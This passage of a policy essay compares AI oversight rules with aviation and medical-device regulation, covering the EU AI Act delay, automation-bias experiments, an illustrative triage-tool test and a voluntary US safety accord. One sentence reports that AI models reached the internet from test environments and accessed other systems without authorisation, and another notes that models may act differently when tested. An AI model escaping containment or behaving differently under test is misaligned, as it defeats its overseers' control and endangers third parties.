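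The high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into products. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay mainly to late standards and late national preparations. Starting on time would have raised costs and might have led countries to interpret the same duties differently. Early in 2026 the Commission also missed its deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, the second such delay, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, and several countries had not named an enforcement body. The journalist Pala (2026) reported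 that industry and member states doubted whether companies and regulators would be ready.

Critics of the delay want different things. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay does not fix this, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real".

People who want more protection object for a different reason. The delay leaves job applicants and patients without the safeguards for sixteen more months, and some may never get them, because systems already on the market when the duties start are largely exempt until someone redesigns them. A later start also means that more systems will be exempt.

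Not every duty needed a standard. A hospital can assign a trained nurse to supervise a triage tool without technical guidance from CEN, and a police force can have two people check a result without it. The EU could have started the deployers' duties and the two-person check on time and postponed only the design duties. Deployers would have had to work with systems not yet designed for oversight, but many already do.

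### Whether overseers catch the errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He proposed instead that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before adopting it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design for oversight, but it does not explicitly require evidence that overseers catch errors.

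Experiments from 2025 mostly support Green's doubts about whether people can oversee AI effectively. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The study also found that they needed guidance on when to overrule the system, which the deployer has to give even if the provider supplies a good override button.

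Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time. Taking a short test of unconscious associations beforehand helped, though much of the problem remained. Participants who took it first were up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

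Training doctors to use AI may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group got sound advice on all six, and the other got deliberately wrong advice on three. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both got sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 23 percentage points.

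The trial was small, and advice that is wrong half the time is unusual. All three experiments used hypothetical cases, so no one's job or health depended on the decisions. A real overseer might be more careful or more tired. None of the three tested an interface built to help people resist bad advice, so they are better evidence about adding a person to an existing system than about what good design could achieve.

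### Writing the duty for a triage tool

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two ways of finding out whether oversight works.

The 2025 paper compares checklists with trials on real users. Checklists are simple, but a system may pass one even if its overseers catch no errors. Trials cost more, and their results depend on the setting. A triage tool needs some checklist items and some user testing.

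In this example, a tool sorts emergency patients into five levels of urgency, and a nurse can change its decision. Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the medical device rules also cover the tool, the provider follows the assessment procedure in those rules. The most dangerous error is to rate a patient as less urgent than they are. The wording and figures below are invented, except for the summary of Article 14.

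| Version | Wording | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Nurses can remain aware of over-reliance and override the tool | How they do it, and how many errors they have to catch |
| Interface requirement | The nurse enters a level before seeing the tool's. If the two differ, the screen shows the readings behind the tool's level, and the nurse chooses with one press | Whether the nurse's first entry is a real judgement |
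| Test | 40 nurses each sort 50 recorded cases at the pace of a busy shift. The tool underrates 5 of each 50 | What counts as failure, and how nurses behave when errors are rare |
| Pass mark | Nurses correct at least 90 percent of the underrated cases and wrongly change at most 5 percent of the others | Individual nurses who miss nearly everything |

An inspector can check the interface requirement in a few minutes. But a nurse who learns that any entry reveals the tool's answer may enter the middle level for every patient. The extra step would also take 50 minutes of nursing time a day, assuming 200 patients at 15 seconds each.

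The test includes 200 underrated cases (40 × 5). Suppose 36 nurses correct all five of theirs and the other four correct only one each. Together they correct 184, or 92 percent, so the tool passes even though one nurse in ten misses most of the errors. The regulator could also set a minimum for each nurse, such as four out of five, but each nurse would then need more cases. With only five, a nurse who corrects 90 percent of errors in the long run would still miss two or more about 8 percent of the time, so about three out of 40 such nurses would fail by chance.

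Errors are also much more common in the test than they would be in a hospital, which probably keeps the nurses alert. If the real error rate is one patient in 200, a test at that rate would need 40,000 cases to include 200 errors, or 1,000 cases for each nurse, and few providers would pay for that.

The 90 percent figure also needs to be justified. In a hospital with 200 patients a day, the tool would underrate one patient a day, and nurses who caught 90 percent of these errors would miss about 36 a year. That would be much better than nurses working alone if they underrated two patients a day, but worse if they underrated one a month. The test therefore needs a second group of nurses who sort the same cases without the tool.

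Once the tool is in use, the hospital can check its logs for signs that nurses are overseeing the tool less closely. If nurses changed 6 percent of the tool's levels in the first month and 1 percent in the sixth, with the same tool and similar patients, they may have stopped checking them.

### Who inspects and what they can fine

National market surveillance authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has exclusive responsibility for two groups of systems, with some exceptions. One is systems built on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, when the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system. The other is AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority would supervise a triage tool that a start-up built on another company's model, as well as the hospital that used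 it.

The European Union gave the AI Office powers to demand information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. If a national authority asks it to act, the AI Office has four months to say whether it will.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives the maximum fines. A provider or deployer that breaches its high-risk duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, about twice the most NHTSA could fine Tesla for not answering its questions about the Cybercab. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. Each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, and a public hospital might face no fine at all.

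The authority must first prove a breach, which is easy when a second reviewer is missing but much harder when the claim is that nurses cannot effectively oversee a tool that has an override button, a manual and a training course. If the provider has followed a cited standard, the authority must also rebut the presumption that the tool complies. NHTSA needed 956 crash reports to make a similar case about Autopilot, and a triage tool's mistakes are harder to count because many of the patients were already seriously ill.

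### Systems already on the market

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a type and model rather than each copy, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a stand-alone system by 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same version for years. The exemption also covers deployers, so a private clinic that uses such a tool would not have to assign a trained overseer under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

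Updated software becomes subject to the new duties only if the change is "significant". The explanatory text of the amending law allows sales to continue as long as the design "remains unchanged", but most updates fall between no change and a significant one. A provider that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to keep its updates small, and perhaps to delay a better override screen in case it counts as a significant change. Boeing had a similar reason to leave the 737's alerts unchanged. The EU could reduce this incentive by exempting changes that only improve oversight, or by setting a final date for private systems, as it did for public ones.

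## What aviation regulation has that software regulation lacks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act and section 25.1302 of the US aviation rules both impose a general duty to keep a person in control. Aviation also has approvals, trained crews and accident investigators to support that duty, while most AI software has little of this.

### Eight points of comparison

The last column of the table gives the form of rule that each arrangement helps more.

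| What aviation has | What AI software has | Form of rule it helps more |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Mostly self-assessment in the EU, and no general approval requirement in the United States | General |
| A fixed design with controlled changes | Frequent updates, sometimes to a model that another company supplies | General |
| Licensed operators who retrain regularly | Anyone, or staff whom their employer considers competent | General |
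| A known operating environment | Known for a triage tool, open-ended for a chatbot | Specific |
| Independent accident investigation | No dedicated body outside transport | Specific |
| Shared incident reports | Mostly companies' own disclosures | Specific |
| Few manufacturers | A few makers of the largest models, and thousands of companies that build on them | General |
| Power to stop a whole fleet | Practical for a model its maker hosts, but not for copies people have downloaded | General |

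Approval before use makes general rules easier to apply because the regulator and the manufacturer can agree in advance on what vague phrases mean. The US government has avoided requiring such approval for AI. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that under a June 2026 order, companies would voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out treating this as licensing.

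Cockpit designers can rely on pilots' training, which includes a course on the specific aircraft type and regular simulator checks. The provider of a public chatbot knows almost nothing about its users, so the chatbot needs protections that work for a beginner. A law can specify these protections, such as a confirmation step before the software sends money.

Frequent software updates make specific requirements obsolete, along with the evidence that a product meets a general rule. A trial with 40 nurses proves little about a triage tool if the provider has since replaced the underlying model. Aviation has less of this problem because manufacturers have to show that an approved design still meets the rules after each change.

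Aircraft also fly within known limits of speed, altitude and weather, so regulators can foresee many hazards and require a feature for each. Investigators find some of the hazards that regulators missed. Pilots and controllers reveal others when they confidentially report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A few hundred reports about the same confusing switch give regulators a good basis for a specific requirement.

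AI companies do disclose some incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. These disclosures are useful, but to know how often something happens, rule-makers need everyone to report it in the same way.

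The FAA can study airliner designs closely because there are only a handful of them, from few manufacturers. A regulator could study the few companies that train the largest AI models just as closely. It could not do this for the thousands of employers and software firms that use those models, so it would need requirements for them that an inspector can check quickly.

Because aviation authorities can ground fleets, they can act on hazards that no rule covers. They can also apply newer requirements to old designs. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) includes a new task to make alerting systems on already approved large aircraft meet the European alerting rule "to the maximum extent possible". The EU AI Act, by contrast, exempts most high-risk systems already on the market until someone redesigns them.

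AI software mostly lacks the arrangements that make general rules work. The EU has nevertheless started with a general rule, so it needs to either build some of those arrangements or rely more than aviation does on specific requirements.

### How aviation checks its own software

Aircraft have depended on software for decades, and manufacturers usually develop it under DO-178C, a standard published in 2011. The standard ties the amount of work required to the hazard class of the failure that the software could cause.

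| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Take every decision both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Run every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage target for the code |
| E | None | 0 | None |

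*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that for Level A software, engineers trace every system requirement down through more detailed requirements to the code and its tests, and trace each piece of code back up to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts against the manufacturer even if it works, because nobody has decided what it should do.

For example, three conditions had to hold before MCAS activated: autopilot off, flaps up and a high measured angle of attack. These conditions have eight possible combinations, but Level A coverage requires only four tests. In the first, all three conditions hold and MCAS activates. In each of the other three, a different condition fails and MCAS stays off. Comparing these with the first test shows that each condition affects whether MCAS activates.

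DO-178C is a standard for checking that software does what its requirements specify. The requirements for MCAS did not call for comparing the two sensors, so these checks would not have revealed that a single broken sensor could set MCAS off. The safety assessment and the human factors rules are meant to ensure that the requirements themselves are right.

The DO-178C standard relies on disciplined development, of which tracing is a large part, rather than on measuring how often software fails. To show by testing alone that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

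### Why learned systems do not fit

Suppose a manufacturer's neural network is required to detect a runway in camera images from 5 km away in daylight. Engineers train the network on many labelled images rather than writing code that describes a runway. A training program adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers are mostly right. Nobody can identify which weights implement "in daylight" or which serve no requirement.

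Code coverage is also much less informative for a neural network. The program that runs the network may be a short loop of multiplications and additions, and processing a single image can execute every line. The tests would then meet a Level C coverage target without showing whether the network recognises a snow-covered runway.

The main difficulty for aircraft is that nobody knows in advance what answer a neural network will give for a new image. EASA (2026) makes a similar point, noting that it may be difficult to describe the behaviour of learned systems fully by breaking requirements down into more detailed ones. Zietsman attributes the problem largely to AI systems giving different outputs for the same input, which is true of many chatbots because they choose their words partly at random. An engineer can freeze a network's weights and remove the randomness so that the same image always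 gives the same answer, but this does not make the answers to new images predictable.

The alternative is to test the network across all the conditions in which it will operate. In its guidance, EASA asks for evidence that these conditions contain no safety gaps, and suggests dividing them into small boxes and checking each one. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this a significant engineering hurdle when there are many conditions. Three conditions, such as distance, light and visibility, each split into ten ranges, produce 1,000 boxes, which take about 17 minutes to check at one test a second. Ten conditions produce 10 billion boxes, which would take about 317 years. Engineers can run simulations in parallel and leave out impossible combinations, but one correct answer in a box doesn't prove that the rest of the box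 is safe.

Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, are writing a standard for learned systems in aviation. The standard was still a draft in early October 2026, with publication targeted for 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

### EASA's proposal for AI in aviation

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14, a duty of human oversight written for all kinds of AI, so the EU is now bringing that duty back into aviation.

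The proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that decide or act automatically under a person's supervision. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone training site, lists among the exclusions systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. EASA told the training publisher Halldale that developers would have to retrain models offline and introduce updates through a controlled process (Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*). In effect, EASA is dealing with the missing science by keeping learned systems out of uses where a mistake would be worst.

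According to 120magl, the human factors provisions require the system to explain its outputs well enough for the person using it. They also cover a shared picture of the situation, the division of tasks between person and machine, and error management. EASA acknowledges in its 2026 paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It advises regulators to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

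These are still general requirements. An explanation can help a pilot notice bad advice, but a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may make the answer more convincing. Kairós Aeroespacial, which is developing a system to help crews compare options, says the pilot remains the decision-maker, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The recruiters and doctors who followed wrong AI advice in the oversight experiments were also the decision-makers. A developer would have to test crews with advice that is sometimes wrong, at a rate and in a form the crews do not expect.

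The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to be the only decision-makers and opposes giving AI even limited operational authority where safety is critical. Taken literally, this standard would be stricter than the one applied to ordinary autopilots, which already act by themselves. The association's objection to "black box" systems is more convincing, because engineers can trace why an autopilot turned the aircraft but may not be able to do so for a neural network.

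Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, AVweb reported. A second proposal will apply the framework to areas such as aircraft design and air traffic control. EASA plans to decide on the general specifications and the accompanying means of compliance in 2027. EASA (2026) has also consulted on guidance for more advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or absent.

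### Medical devices as a middle case

Medical device regulation is somewhere between that of aircraft and ordinary software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale, but there are thousands of manufacturers, and designs change often. Nurses are licensed, but not for each model of pump they use.

In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the FDA asks manufacturers to identify critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if someone performs them wrongly or not at all. The FDA uses the severity of the possible harm because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate. The process in IEC 62366-1, an international standard, is similar. The manufacturer describes the users and the setting, works out how use could lead to harm, runs small tests during design and then evaluates the finished interface.

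For the final test, the FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. The number comes from research on a software interface, in which groups of 15 found at least 90 percent of the known problems. If a problem affects a proportion p of users, the chance that a test with n people reveals it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of users the problem affects | Chance that 15 people reveal it |
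|---|---|
| 20 percent | 96 percent |
| 10 percent | 79 percent |
| 1 percent | 14 percent |

Suppose a company is testing a new infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate. Hospital nurses and patients at home will both use it, so the company recruits 15 of each. One critical task is to set a rate of 5.0 millilitres an hour. Fourteen nurses do so, but one misses the decimal point and enters 50, a tenfold overdose.

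Under the FDA's guidance, the company has to find out why the nurse made the error, decide how much harm it could do, and consider whether a better design would prevent it. The guidance does not use a pass mark such as 90 percent, which the pump would meet with 14 out of 15, or 93 percent. Here the company could make the decimal point larger and have the pump reject any rate above a limit set for the drug. It would then repeat the test, because nurses who see too many rejections may learn to override them.

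This approach reveals more from a small sample than a success rate would, because a single error can expose a design fault. The FAA's circular on cockpits treats errors similarly but gives no minimum number of crews to test. AI regulators could copy the FDA's combination of a general duty, a recommended sample size and a duty to explain every serious error.

From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The agency found problems with software, hardware and user interfaces, including screens that did not make clear which units to enter. In 2010 it began asking manufacturers for more evidence before pumps went on sale.

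The hardest case was Baxter's Colleague pump, whose faults included battery failures and software errors. Baxter had been under a court-enforced agreement with the FDA since 2006. In April 2010 it proposed starting the latest corrections in 2012 and finishing them in 2013. The FDA responded by ordering Baxter to recall and destroy the pumps, as many as 200,000 of which were in use.

Hospitals could not switch them off immediately because patients needed the drugs, so they were given until July 2012 to find replacements. Grounding an airliner is expensive but safe, while withdrawing a medical device can harm people. Withdrawing AI that hospitals or emergency services depend on may become harmful too, so a power to stop it should come with a plan for working without it.

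The FDA also has a partial solution for AI devices that are updated often, called a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

A hypothetical tool flags chest X-rays for urgent review. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners if the tool still catches at least 92 percent of urgent cases and correctly clears at least 88 percent of the others. A retrained version catches 94 percent but clears only 86 percent, so the company cannot release it under the plan, although it misses fewer patients. Among 950 patients without an urgent condition, it would raise 133 false alarms, compared with the 114 permitted, and the extra alarms could reduce trust in the tool, as nuisance alerts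 can in a cockpit.

This kind of plan suits a tool with one job and a measurable result. To protect human oversight, the plan should also require a new user test whenever an update changes the display, the frequency of alerts or the kinds of mistakes the tool makes.

### The White House Accord

General-purpose AI models, which can write, program and operate other software, have no single job to test. In the United States, the main safety arrangement for their developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

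The Accord has four layers: controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. It is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed to in December.

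| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These commitments concern the company's management. None of them covers what a user sees, which actions need a person's approval or how quickly someone can stop the software. A company could meet every deadline and still sell an agent that deletes files without asking. The internal controls may reduce the number of dangerous actions, but they don't give the user a way to notice or reverse one.

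Given these dates, the auditors may also start work before there is a minimum standard to audit against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, and Stan adds that it sets no date for the auditors to finish. Each company chooses its own auditor. Boeing's delegated employees at least had to apply the FAA's rules, but the company still put undue pressure on them.

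Still, the Accord could be useful fairly quickly. If the six companies published their standards and their auditors' findings in a common format, a future regulator could see which controls work and require them by law.

### Whether AI needs a regulator like the FAA

People who favour an aviation-style regulator can argue that the threat of later punishment is not enough for AI models, just as it is not enough for other products that could cause a catastrophe. An agency that approves models before release can demand evidence while the company still has a reason to supply it. NHTSA's dispute with Tesla shows how much harder it is to get that evidence after a product has been sold.

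Some of the industry agrees. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI called in June for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits and whistleblower protection. The Decoder suggests that business interests probably played a part too, since such reviews favour large, well-funded companies. If an approval cost $5 million, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 percent of it, while one with $10 million would spend half. Expensive certification may also be one reason aviation has so few manufacturers.

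A more practical objection is that approval could be too slow. Suppose it takes six months and a company has a new model ready every three. By the time the agency approves the first, two more are waiting, and users are stuck with an older model that may be less safe. Pre-approved change plans would help with small updates, but less with a new model whose abilities surprise even its developer. The agency would also have to compete with the companies it regulates to hire people who can judge the evidence.

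An airliner also has a narrower range of uses than an AI model. It carries people between airports, whereas the same model may draft a letter, advise a patient and control a computer within an hour. Each use needs a different form of human control. Requiring confirmation before every action makes sense for bank transfers, but it would make a writing assistant very tedious, and people would soon confirm without reading.

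The hardest problem is probably the lack of an agreed measure of safe behaviour. Aviation regulators can count fatal accidents per million flights, but nobody has an equivalent for a general-purpose AI model. People disagree about which outputs are harmful and how to count them, and a model may behave differently when tested. Without a reliable test, a licence could become a formality or depend on the opinions of individual officials.

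This objection is weaker for some hazards. The FAA approves cockpits by testing particular tasks, even though it cannot predict error rates. A regulator could similarly test whether a model helps an untrained person attack a computer network, without first defining safe behaviour in general. This would support an approval process that tests the largest models for a short list of severe dangers. The regulator of each use, such as the FDA for a diagnostic tool, would be better placed to regulate human oversight, because it knows who the overseer is and how much time that person has.

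### What regulators could copy now

Several aviation practices need money and legal authority but no scientific breakthrough.

- **Incident reports and investigators.** A confidential reporting system could start with the companies that already disclose incidents. Investigators would need a legal right to logs and to the exact version of the model involved.
- **Disclosure of automatic actions.** AI companies could list every action their software can take without a person's approval, much as aircraft manufacturers must now disclose systems that act without a pilot's command.
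- **Control of changes.** Providers of tools with a narrow purpose could freeze each version, record what changed and repeat the tests that the change affects.
- **Tests with real users.** The FDA's method works for any tool with identifiable users and critical tasks, including the hiring and triage software that the EU AI Act covers.
- **Limits on use.** Regulators could follow EASA and keep learned systems out of functions where one error could be catastrophic, until developers have better evidence.
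- **Suspension.** A regulator could require companies that host their own models to be able to withdraw a version within hours. Downloaded copies would need controls before release, since nobody can reliably call them back.

Zietsman also proposes applying aviation's standards for documents to the written instructions that govern an AI system. The instructions would have to define success, explain how someone will check the outputs and state when the instructions expire. This is sensible and would take little effort, but a model may not follow its instructions even if they are complete.

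Other practices depend on research. Engineers need a substitute for tracing code to requirements, such as a dependable way to find out what a neural network has learned and where it will fail. They also need to show that tests cover the conditions a system will meet, which is hard for a runway detector and may be impossible for a chatbot that people use for all kinds of tasks.

Regulators also cannot yet predict how often an overseer will miss an error, and aviation has no solution for them to copy. Incident reports could help if they included the mistakes that people caught. Suppose hospitals reported 900 wrong triage levels that nurses corrected and 100 that reached patients. The nurses would have caught 90 percent of the known errors, but the true figure would be lower if some errors were never discovered.
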